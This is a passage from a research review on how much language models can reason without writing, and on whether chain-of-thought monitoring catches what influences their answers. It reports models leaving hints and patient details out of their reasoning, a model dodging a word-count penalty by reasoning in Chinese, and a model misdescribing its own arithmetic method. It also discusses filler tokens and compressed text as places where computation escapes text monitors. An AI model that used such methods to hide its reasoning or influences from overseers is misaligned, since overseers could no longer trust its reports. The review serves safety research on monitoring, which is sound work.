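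In tasks with many turns, a model that may only call tools, with no words in between, also sees what each call returned, which enters at the bottom layer like any other token. The model can use the computer much as Ballard's participants used the pattern of blocks, by looking again instead of remembering. Leading models did very well on these tasks, but that is weak evidence of how much they can do in one pass, and a monitor could have read every tool call. The team left most of the long tasks out of its main estimate, which is based on questions with short answers.

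The human time for a task is the average time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. The horizon therefore compares a model that isn't allowed to write anything down with people who can use paper. Some benchmarks came with human times. The team ran small trials to get times for others, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest after seeing examples of real times.

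GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, slightly less than Greenblatt had reported for an older model. The two figures are hard to compare because one refers to talented students doing mathematics and the other to a broad mixture of tasks. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for some decisions that a model makes in one go, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They think it is probably too little for long-term planning, such as deciding to collude with other copies of itself. They are judging how long such thoughts take rather than measuring it.

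The team regards its figure as a lower bound. Reasoning models have learned to write before they answer, so answering at once is unfamiliar to them, and better prompts might get more out of them. A model might also learn to hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. However, a model that could do three minutes' work silently may still write out its reasoning, as some models do even when they don't need to.

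### A trend and a forecast that failed

Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Over four years, the horizon would grow more than 400-fold at the fast end of that interval and about fourfold at the slow end.

The team got this interval by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of the benchmarks, questions and attempts it had. Some benchmarks had a strong influence, particularly two about detecting or carrying out sabotage, but leaving out any one benchmark did not change the result much, and neither did adding the longer tasks. Resampling shows how much the result depends on which of the 43 benchmarks are included, but not whether those benchmarks require thinking similar to what a dangerous plan would need.

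When models can write, the length of the software tasks they can do has doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as when they can't. Over two years, that is a sixteenfold increase with writing and about a fourfold increase without. Ward and colleagues trace the difference to the period after GPT-4, when most of the gains came from written reasoning. The two trends come from different tasks, so the ratio of the two task lengths would mean little. But up to the spring of 2026, leading models seem to have relied on written reasoning for a growing share of what they could do, which is good for monitoring that depends on reading it.

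The forecast from the same trend was about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran the same tasks on GPT-6 Astra and found that its horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, so it passed the 2028 figure before the end of 2026. Although the trend was fitted to seven years of models, its forecast proved too low within months, which is the direction of error that matters for safety.

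### Which tasks need the text

Whether a model fails a task without writing could depend on how much it has to hold in memory, as it does for people, or on how many steps rely on the results of earlier ones. It could instead depend on how familiar the task is, since a model that has practised a kind of problem often enough may have learned a shortcut.

The growth rates don't help much in deciding between them. *Think Fast* split its questions by domain and found doubling times ranging from 246 to 387 days, which over three years is the difference between a 22-fold increase and a sevenfold one. But each domain mixes long and short chains, and heavy and light loads, so single tasks are more informative.

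In the main estimate, Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks that take people under a minute, badly on those that take about five minutes, and well again on those that take about an hour, which doesn't fit a smooth falling curve. Nearly all the tasks above half an hour came from a single benchmark, in which the model reads the record of another AI agent's work and judges whether the agent was secretly sabotaging it. Leading models detected more than half of the cases of sabotage and wrongly flagged about 1% of the records without sabotage, though the error bars were large.

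The likely explanation is that people spend most of the hour reading. A person reads a long record one line at a time and has to remember earlier pages while reading later ones, whereas a transformer processes the whole record in parallel. If one suspicious command is enough to reveal the saboteur, the judgment requires few sequential steps, so the model has little need to write even though the task is long and demanding for a person.

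The opposite case is a chain of lookups. The model gets a table of links, such as "A leads to F" and "F leads to C", and has to say where it ends up after following several of them. It has to remember only one item at a time, but it can't start a lookup until it has finished the previous one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much higher scores than before on this task and several others. The others it lists are a task called "hash", causal reasoning, the Sally-Anne test, all of the suite's puzzles, and ARC-AGI-1 and 2. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and the question is where Sally will look. In ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the test-taker works out the rule behind a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. According to the post, all of these tasks require serial reasoning.

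That is close to what we would expect if the number of serial steps limits what a model can do without writing. When models answer at once, a new model should gain most on the tasks where earlier models ran out of steps. If memory load were the limit, we would expect a different list of tasks, because following links or remembering where Sally left her marble requires very little memory.

It isn't a clean test, however. The researchers labelled the tasks as requiring serial reasoning, but nobody seems to have counted the steps in each one beforehand. Astra may also have had more practice on puzzles. ARC-AGI partly guards against that explanation because each puzzle has its own rule, but a model can still get used to the kind of rule that such puzzles tend to have.

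Lack of familiarity is the likelier reason the Qwen3 models failed to follow even four rotations without writing. The table compares that failure and the tasks above with the digit-repetition test from the memory experiments. Its ratings for load and steps are rough.

| Task | Load | Dependent steps | Familiarity | Result without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating 50 digits | Heavy | Few | High | Almost perfect in six open models |
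| Finding sabotage in a long record | Heavy | Probably few | Moderate | More than half caught |
| Following a chain of links | Light | Many | Low | Much better in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models |
| Following four rotations | Light | Four | Low | At most 3% right in Qwen3 models |

Load is the worst predictor here, because models can do both heavy tasks without writing, while at least some models fail each of the light ones. The number of serial steps correctly separates the tasks models can do from those they fail, but so does familiarity, because the tasks with long chains are also the unfamiliar ones. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to train a model thoroughly on short and long versions of the same unfamiliar task and see whether length alone still makes it fail. An experiment by He and colleagues did roughly that with small networks and rearrangements of five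 objects, and length still mattered. No such experiment is on record for leading models.

A model may also score low without writing just because the task is hard. The *Think Fast* data allow a partial check, because one measure includes only questions that o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had solved in writing at least once. If a stronger model fails one of these questions without writing, the most likely reason is that it couldn't write out its reasoning.

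### Minutes, tokens and steps

The same measure was meant to address the complaint that human time is a strange unit for what happens inside a network. The team had o3-mini attempt each question eight times and used the length of its shortest successful chain of thought as the question's difficulty. Using the shortest removes some of the repeated checking that reasoning models tend to do. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days. This narrower interval overstates the precision of the estimate, because the team allowed for errors in the human times but not in the token counts.

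To write 1,500 tokens, o3-mini ran its whole network 1,500 times in a row, but the questions don't require that many sequential steps. GPT-5.5 gets the answer half the time in one pass or a handful of them, and its network can't be hundreds of times as deep. So most of what o3-mini wrote on these questions must have been wording, checking, facts stored in the larger model's weights, or work that a network can do in parallel. The token count is a better unit than minutes in one respect, since it doesn't include the time a person takes to read, but it still depends on how one particular model writes.

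Another problem with human minutes is that they depend on the tools a person is allowed. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes several minutes with a pencil and a few seconds with a calculator. *Think Fast* allowed calculators, so it counts this as a very short task, although it is far from trivial for a network. Factual questions cause the opposite error, because a person may need minutes to work out something that a model recalls at once, and the model then gets credit for minutes of reasoning it never did. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include some factual recall and that the headline figure therefore measures reasoning imperfectly.

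The no-CoT horizon has also grown much faster than the opaque serial depth of open models, which Sheffield and colleagues estimate doubles every three to four years. If depth grew at a similar rate in the closed models in *Think Fast*, most of the growth in the horizon came from greater knowledge or more efficient use of the available steps, rather than from extra steps. This is consistent with Pachocki and colleagues' finding that models which predict text better after their first stage of training also reason better without writing.

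### How far to trust the estimates

Too few of the tasks are long. One benchmark supplies nearly all of those above half an hour, so the right-hand end of each curve depends on that benchmark's peculiarities. The team points out that its full suite contains more long tasks and that including them changes the trend only slightly. But the added tasks mostly have many turns or long answers, and those are the tasks where it is hardest to be sure that a model isn't reasoning in its output. The shortage matters more for GPT-6 Astra, whose horizon is close to the top of the scale, than it did for GPT-5.5, whose horizon was in a range with plenty of tasks.

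Contamination is a particular danger when testing what models can do without writing. If a question and its answer were in the training data, a model can give the answer without reasoning, and the result looks the same as silent reasoning. Training on the answer helps a model less when it writes out its working, because it might have solved the problem anyway. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained on older benchmarks, which could produce a rising trend by itself. The team keeps its datasets private and shares them on request, which protects future tests but can't undo earlier exposure to benchmarks that were already public.

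The human times are the least certain part. When the team used only questions with measured times, the doubling time hardly changed, at 349 days, but the interval grew to between 166 and 1,883 days. At the slow end, the horizon would double about once in five years. So the steady yearly doubling depends heavily on Claude's estimates of how long people take. Those estimates may well be good, since the doubling time stayed almost the same without them. Timing a few hundred more people would settle how fast the horizon is doubling.

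## Computation behind meaningless or shortened text

A model that must answer immediately has very little text after the question over which to compute. Researchers can add text without letting the model write any reasoning, for example by putting a row of dots before the answer. If the dots raise the model's score, the network must be doing useful computation at positions where a monitor sees only dots.

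### Dots in place of reasoning

In the first tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks when they received filler tokens, which are tokens with no bearing on the question. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that the transformer architecture can benefit from such tokens. They trained a four-layer transformer to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

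When the list had twelve three-digit numbers, models without dots got 66% of lists right, which is close to guessing, while models with dots got them all right. Each dot can hold the sum of one pair of numbers. The next layer checks whether a third number cancels that sum, and the answer position then checks all the dots for a match. No pair's sum depends on another's, so the network can compute all the sums at the same time.

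The models learned to use the dots from training data in which half the examples had the pair sums in their place. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. Training on written reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach the skill either. Pfau and colleagues therefore expected large models to use filler only if ordinary text gave them enough examples of reasoning that splits into parallel parts.

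Large models have learned to use filler text without special training. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 900 mostly easy competition problems and made it answer immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer. Other filler and repeating the question worked about as well. The wording that introduced the filler made almost no difference, so the model probably wasn't just responding to a hint that it should take care. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, was the first model that Greenblatt found to benefit. For models that can use repeats, they increase the no-CoT time horizon by about 0.4 doublings, for example from three minutes to four. However, the problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and the gain may come entirely from better arithmetic.

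### Room without depth

Each dot gives the model another token position to compute on in parallel, but it adds no layers. The dots therefore don't let the model take more steps in a row, as a pause before answering would let a person do.

Extra columns help because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The computation at a question's opening words can't use its ending, so only the few columns after the question can use all of it. Filler placed after the question adds more of these columns. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler before the question gave no benefit on their tasks. A second copy of the question also helps, because every word in it can draw on the whole first copy. In another puzzle from Pfau and colleagues, the key for decoding a list came at the end. Their small model got 79% right without filler and 94% with it.

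But the dots don't carry any results back to the first layer, because each dot is the same token whatever the network has computed. Counting from 1 to 300 doesn't carry results back either, since each number is determined by the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that slightly idealized transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial amount of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC0, the class that constant-depth circuits can solve.

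Filler text should therefore help most when a model has many combinations to check or several facts to look up. Assuming TC0 and NC1 differ, it can't enable a network to track five cups through a list of shuffles of any length. It also didn't help the small transformers that He and colleagues trained on that task.

Filler can still help with a chain of steps if the chain is short enough for the model's layers to complete. Brauer and colleagues gave two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, problems such as "If ab is 51 and da is 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller when the models had to recall two facts and add them, from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek and from 27% to 36% for Kimi, even though models can recall two facts in parallel.

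To see what the dots were doing, Brauer and colleagues translated DeepSeek's activations at every layer into words, using the step that normally turns the final layer's output into a choice of token. Without dots, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots seem to have spread the usual single-pass calculation over more positions without adding sequential steps, though this is based on a visual comparison on one task.

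They also tested whether the model used what it stored at the dots by replacing the attention data saved there with data from another problem. When the task was to recall one fact and add a given number, the model switched to the other problem's answer 13% of the time, and that answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates. Here, unlike in the memory tests in earlier sections, an unwritten intermediate result affects the answer.

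A monitor that reads only text would miss this computation, but someone with access to the activations might detect it. Brauer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the fifty words that stood out most across the dots, without the question or the answer. It named the hidden values in 82% to 94% of the problems that the models had solved. The researchers chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names, which the models had no reason to conceal. An intention to deceive may not show up as one word. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines whether similar tools can recover what a monitor would have learned from written reasoning when a model is designed to reason in activations instead of text.

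A model can also write its own filler. When Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, not to reason in words, it wrote filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46% with 25 counting tokens. A monitor could easily flag a model that counts to 25 before a difficult answer, but would have more trouble flagging one that restates the question first.

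### Using one recalled fact to find another

Many questions require a model to look up one fact to determine which fact to look up next. To name the element whose atomic number is Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model must first look up his age at death (86) and then the element with that number (radon). Each lookup is a "hop", and a question with two or more hops is a small test of serial reasoning inside the network.

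A model can also easily pass the test by accident, because its training data may contain the two facts together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. So they had the ability, but it depended on how they had learned the facts.

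Newer models do better with real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, chained together unrelated facts about chemical elements, US states, prize winners and the like. GPT-4 got about 10% of the two-hop questions right and 4% of the three-hop questions. Two later models did better, especially when the prompt counted to 300 before the answer:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
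|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and discarded any answers that came with reasoning. Greenblatt estimated a just under 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores.

No model did much better than chance with four hops. If the fourth hop had reduced Gemini's accuracy by the same proportion as the third did, it would still have answered about 19% of the four-hop questions correctly. The actual drop was steeper, as we would expect if the network runs out of layers, although the four-hop questions may also involve more obscure facts.

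Other evidence points to the layers. Brauer and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers found the result of the first hop in a network's early layers and the result of the second in later ones. When they copied activations from a late layer back to an earlier one, the model corrected up to 66% of its wrong answers. Apparently, the first result was computed too late for the layers that could have used it. Writing it down would similarly have returned it to the first layer.

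Greenblatt also tested models on sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 got 86% of these right, but 7% when it instead had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same change lowered the score from 89% to 36%. The facts came from nearly the same set, so most of the drop must come from the extra lookup. The number of facts to recall also mattered. Models were better at adding several facts than at following the same number of hops, but by less than Greenblatt had expected.

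These scores may make models look safer than they are. As Greenblatt points out, the facts a model would need for sabotage are probably much more closely associated than Tesla's age and radon. When the prompt listed every link of the chain in a table and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 followed three-hop chains perfectly and four-hop chains more than 75% of the time.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

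In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They built an approximate copy of the network from parts that respond to recognizable things, such as a number ending in 9, and followed how those parts influenced one another. The model estimated the size of the sum and, in parallel, used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

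When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This differs from the method they had found in the network.

The model's explanation of how it added was probably a guess, like an adult's explanation of how they know that 3 and 4 make 7. It sounds authoritative because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations. The model learned to do addition separately, from sums and their answers, and nothing in its training required its explanations to match its method.

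The case shows that we shouldn't rely on a model's later account of work it did in a single pass. It is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the model gave its explanation after the answer and did not use it to get there. If the model had written out the carry first and built on it, the text would have been part of the calculation.

### Fewer words for the same steps

Filler adds text that contains no reasoning. Developers more often want the same reasoning in less text, because every token takes time and costs money. When a chain gets shorter and the answers stay right, the model may have written the same steps in fewer words. It may instead have moved steps into its activations, where a monitor can't read them, or started writing steps in a form that only the model can use.

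Dropping the wording is the least worrying of these, and models have plenty to drop. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried 31 prompts that asked for different kinds of brevity. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, gave these results on a set of university-level mathematics questions:

| Instruction | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
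| Think step by step | 586 | 81% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% |
| Respond in Chinese | 326 | 75% |
| Use only numbers or equations | 222 | 79% |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79% |
| Use only bullet points | 185 | 75% |
| Give only the final answer | 10 | 42% |

The model could leave out about two-thirds of the text and lose two percentage points of accuracy. People who practised mental multiplication similarly shortened their spoken working, and a listener could still check it.

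Lee and colleagues found that length mattered far more than style. They propose that each question has a "token complexity", a number of tokens below which the model fails and above which it succeeds, however it phrases its reasoning. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed about 53 tokens, and only two of the 31 prompts gave results that didn't fit this threshold. Across models and question sets, the best threshold for each question correctly classified about 90% to 97% of the results as successes or failures.

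That figure slightly overstates the support for the idea, because Lee and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the results, and a question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, fits some threshold automatically. But if the thresholds are roughly right, GPT-4o needed an average of 121 tokens on the questions in the table, about a fifth of what it wrote by default.

Token complexity depends on the model as well as the question. On school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku needed 42 tokens on average and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 18, though both got at least 95% right when they reasoned at normal length. The larger model presumably did more computation per token. We therefore can't use a threshold measured on one model to infer how much a stronger one must write.

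### Training models to be brief

A model is more likely to do reasoning steps internally, without writing them out, if it is trained to be brief than if it is only prompted to be. A prompt applies only when it is given, while training can change how the model works, much as practice lets a child remember a sum instead of counting.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for short, correct reasoning. Another model then rated its chains of thought from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the reasoning needed for the answer and whether a person could follow it. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps, and it fell less on two other sets of questions. The losses came quickly but are modest, and further training can recover part of them.

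Such ratings can't show why a step is missing. The model may now do it internally, or may never have needed it. A developer could test this by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning, both before and after the training. If it solves more problems this way after training, it has probably learned to do some of the steps internally. The developer could also give the shortened chain to a weaker model and see whether it can still follow the argument. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) argues for judging chains partly by their effect on weaker models, because monitors are often weaker than the models they watch.

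Shorter reasoning might also hide what influenced an answer. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train three small open models to write less. One cut off every chain at a fixed length, one gave the model a target length in the prompt, and one rewarded the model for chains shorter than its other attempts at the same problem.

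The researchers measured faithfulness by testing whether a chain of thought helped other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. It helped significantly less in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. Before training, one model almost always based its diabetes predictions on a patient's blood glucose, and its chains named glucose as the reason. After training, its chains had lost little information and still named glucose, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably, so the chains were less useful for predicting them.

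Monitors did better in tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who added information that might sway the model and checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain that it had. When the information was about what the user wanted to hear, the monitor could usually detect its influence even in chains that were 70% shorter. When it was a misleading remark in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain answer, monitoring stayed reliable until the compression became severe. At the tightest limit, the monitoring score for one model fell from 0.87 to 0.62, where 1 means that the monitor makes no mistakes.

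Some of the shortened chains no longer mentioned the remark. Others mentioned it but treated it as agreement with a conclusion the model had supposedly reached on medical grounds. The drop correlated with how much a chain had shrunk relative to the original model's chains, rather than with its absolute length, so a developer can't set one safe minimum length for all models.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that disagree. One found that penalizing chain length made toy tasks harder to monitor. The other found no consistent effect from penalizing the number of words, but its models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. This presumably worked because the program counted words by the spaces between them, and Chinese is written without spaces between words.

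### Text that people can't read

Reasoning written in Chinese is a problem only for a monitor that can't read Chinese. A private code would be harder to read, and people can develop something similar with practice. If the runner who memorized digits as running times had written those times in a notebook, the work would be on the page, but only a reader who knew the system could recover the digits.

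OpenAI's o3 has written phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its chains of thought. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that this is probably drift and not an efficient shorthand, because a shorthand would have little reason to repeat a word. In this view, o3's style drifted because nothing in its training rewarded it for writing as people do. The repeated words could also have served as filler, and we can't tell from the text alone which explanation is right.

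Some apparent evidence for private codes did not replicate. A researcher who posts as Jozdien reported that DeepSeek R1 often wrote gibberish while answering hard science questions. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the test with R1 hosted by a different company. A judge model had given 20% of the original chains of thought an illegibility score of 7 or more, but none of the new ones scored above 5.

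The new version of R1 was also right more often. On the questions where the original chains were least legible, wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. The gibberish therefore probably came from a fault in how the first company ran the model. Jozdien found the new results convincing, but pointed out that a garbled chain could be worse than a clear one and still help the model, which would still be a problem for monitoring.

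Researchers could test this by editing a model's odd passages before it answers. If removing a passage doesn't lower accuracy, the model didn't need it. If removing it lowers accuracy but replacing it with dots restores accuracy, the passage was filler. If only the original words restore accuracy, the model is using their content, and a monitor would have to learn what they mean.

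## A diagnosis task where the reasoning was necessary but left out an influence

Researchers agree that when a model could have answered without a chain of thought, the one it writes can leave out something that influenced the answer. Since 2025 they have argued about whether this also happens when the model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer.

### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought leaves out an influence by adding a hint to the prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an extra line saying, for example, that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A without mentioning the professor in its chain of thought, the chain has probably left out a cause of the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests with hints in 2025 and, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*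 (2026), found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

The rate at which models acknowledge hints varies widely between models, and between a model's chain of thought and its final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains but in none of its answers. A chain that leaves out the hint can still be partly accurate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that such a chain can still pass other tests of faithfulness, such as checking whether the answer changes when dots replace the chain.

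Some of the unmentioned hints may have had no effect at all. In an evaluation that Anthropic published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the hint gave the right answer to a question the model had just failed, so a correct second attempt counted as use of the hint. METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, checked this by giving the same model 198 hard science questions twice, with no hint either time. Of the 52 questions it got wrong at first, it got 16 right on the second attempt. With a hint in the prompt, the test would have counted those 16 as hints that the model had used without saying so. (Anthropic's later work partly corrects for guessing.)

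### The reply from necessity

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that these failures occur on tasks that don't require a chain of thought, and that monitoring becomes much more reliable when the model needs one. METR independently reached a similar conclusion.

METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those that a model failed in all ten attempts. It then wrote 131 clues to the answers. Some state the answer, while others require the model to work it out, such as one that gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of mock Latin. METR classified a clue as requiring a chain of thought if a model that saw only the clue and had to answer immediately was right at most 1% of the time.

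With clues of this kind, METR examined 21,272 chains from three models and found only three that plausibly hid the use of the clue. Its standard was fairly lenient. A chain passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. If the clue was "7 + 8 × 2", a model could multiply 8 by 2 and add 7, claim that the idea of multiplying came from a dream, and still pass. When METR required models to say that they had used a clue, they did not do so reliably, even when the clue was complex. The lenient standard still makes sense for monitoring, because a monitor can see the arithmetic even if the model gives a false reason for it.

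METR also built a detector that read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the chains that used a clue and 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that the models could understand without writing anything, probably because a chain that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it looks odd. But the models often ignored the clues unless METR firmly told them to use them, and this instruction may have made them mention the clues more. The chains with and without clues also came from different kinds of prompt, which may have made them easier to tell apart than they would be for a real monitor.

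The result has held up on newer models. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested 11 models from six families. All of them followed simple hints without saying so more often than chance would explain. The excess was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. When a model had to work out what the hint meant, the excess was at most 5 points. Dhoot and Hao note that the models may have been unable to work out the hint silently, or may have been less inclined to use it.

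They also found that the need for a chain of thought depends on the model as well as the task. Most of the models needed one to decode a hint that involved multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Even when models could decode a hint without a chain of thought, they left it out of their reasoning less than 30% of the time. A monitor can therefore sometimes see reasoning that a model writes out by habit, even though the model doesn't need to.

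The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has adopted the argument from necessity in an issue brief. It considers monitoring most effective against harms that require complex reasoning, and warns that monitoring will miss harms that don't.

In METR's tests, the model needed its chain of thought to work out the clue. A model might instead need the chain for the rest of a task while something else in the prompt influences its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) notes that a chain can be necessary and still leave out important information that was in the prompt. METR also expected simple influences to go unnoticed, such as a model considering a protected characteristic when it reviews a CV.

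### Sex and the thyroid

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for such influences in tasks where the models needed to write. They used four sets of questions:

| Task | Possible answers | Details they removed one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose a thyroid patient, from real records of the 1980s | 10 conditions | 22 facts, such as age, sex, medication and laboratory results |
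| Diagnose a simulated patient from an interview | 48 conditions | Age, sex and each interview answer |
| Name an Olympic athlete's sport | 14 sports | 8 facts, such as height, country and host city |
| Answer a multiple-choice question with a hint | The options given | The hint |

The researchers included the hint questions to check their method against earlier work. On the other three tasks, they examined whether a given detail helped the model reach the correct answer. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and two Gemma 4 models, the larger with 31 billion parameters. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B.

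To test whether the chain of thought was necessary, the researchers filled in the words "The final answer is:" before the model could reason, and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer. They counted the chain as necessary if that probability was below 0.01. In the thyroid task, a random guess would be right 10% of the time, so a model below 1% strongly favoured wrong diagnoses before it wrote anything. Its reasoning was therefore not a justification of a correct answer it had already reached. The test doesn't rule out that training could have taught the model to answer correctly at once.

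They then deleted the sentence or phrase containing one detail, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model was right with and without it. They kept a case only if the detail raised the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points, and they counted a detail only if it did so in more than five cases with the same diagnosis. Otherwise, they could have mistaken a quirk of one prompt for a real influence.

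These comparisons used up to 2,000 chains for each version of a prompt. The researchers chose the cases using half of the chains and calculated the results from the other half. Using the same chains for both would have favoured cases where the effect looked large by chance and made the monitoring look worse than it was.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether each chain used the detail in its reasoning. Merely repeating the detail did not count, because models often begin by summarizing the patient. In one printed example, Qwen3-8B calls the patient "a 61-year-old male" in its second sentence and doesn't discuss his sex again. The judge's labels matched human labels about 93% to 95% of the time. When the researchers checked ten chains for each apparent failure, they agreed with the judge every time.

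In the thyroid cases that qualified, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average. A detail called "query on thyroxine", which records whether there is a question about the patient taking that hormone, influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never included either one as a reason. In the simulated interviews, the chains also often left out the influence of age and sex.

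The models could hardly have done these tasks without writing out their reasoning, and the influences came from ordinary facts about the patient. METR's detector would have had little evidence to detect, because reasoning from hormone levels to a reasonable diagnosis doesn't look like cheating.

On the hint questions, Qwen3-8B never needed a chain of thought to reach the hinted answer, which is consistent with the reply from necessity. But Qwen3-4B and the smaller Gemma model sometimes gave the hinted answer only after writing a chain, and some of those chains left out the hint. So even on the kind of question that started the dispute, some omissions can't be explained by the model already having its answer before it wrote the chain.

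### From answer rates to a score

The figures of 19% and 24% come from a comparison of rates. Suppose a model diagnoses the same patient 1,000 times with the patient's sex in the prompt and 1,000 times without it. It is right 500 times with the detail and 380 times without it. If it can reach the correct answer without help from the detail no more often than in the second set, at least 120 of the 500 correct answers depended on the detail:

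(0.50 − 0.38) / 0.50 = 0.24

Epidemiologists call this the excess fraction and use it to compare how often a disease occurs in people with and without some exposure.

Now suppose that 3% of the 500 correct answers, or 15, come with a chain that gives the patient's sex as a reason. A monitorable chain should do so in at least 120 cases. The score is the share mentioned divided by the share required:

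0.03 / 0.24 = 0.125

If the chains of thought mention the detail more often than required, the score is 1. *Monitoring Monitorability* introduced this measure, and Bürger and colleagues added the condition that the model must need its chain of thought. In the thyroid task, the scores for sex and the thyroxine query were close to zero.

The excess fraction is a minimum for the share of answers that a detail influenced, because the detail can also influence an answer that the model would have reached anyway. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a laboratory value that a model relies on every time. The model is always right when it has the value, and right half the time when it must use other evidence. The excess fraction is 0.5, although the value influenced every answer the model gave with it.

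The score is also an upper limit on how often a monitor detects the influence in answers that the detail actually caused, as Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Be Monitored*. In the example above, the detection rate is 0.125 only if all 15 mentions fall among the 120 answers that needed the detail. They could all fall among the other 380, in which case the monitor would have detected the influence in none of those 120 answers.

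Fu and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the detection rate, which can be well below 1 even when the score is perfect. If 450 of the 500 chains mention the patient's sex, the score is 1. But the 50 that don't could all be among the 120 answers that depended on it, so the true detection rate could be as low as 70 out of 120, or 58%. The two limits can also move in opposite directions. When Fu and colleagues trained one small model to disclose such influences more often, its upper limit on one task rose by 12 points while its lower limit fell by 6.

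Low scores are therefore much better evidence than high ones. This helps Bürger and colleagues, whose main claim is that monitoring can fail. They also had the judge count borderline mentions as real uses of the detail, which raises the scores.

### Four levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough to ask whether a task requires a chain of thought. A monitor looks for something in particular, such as the influence of a patient's age or a plan to cheat, and the model may not need to write in order to process that. They propose four levels, each of which includes the requirements of the one before:

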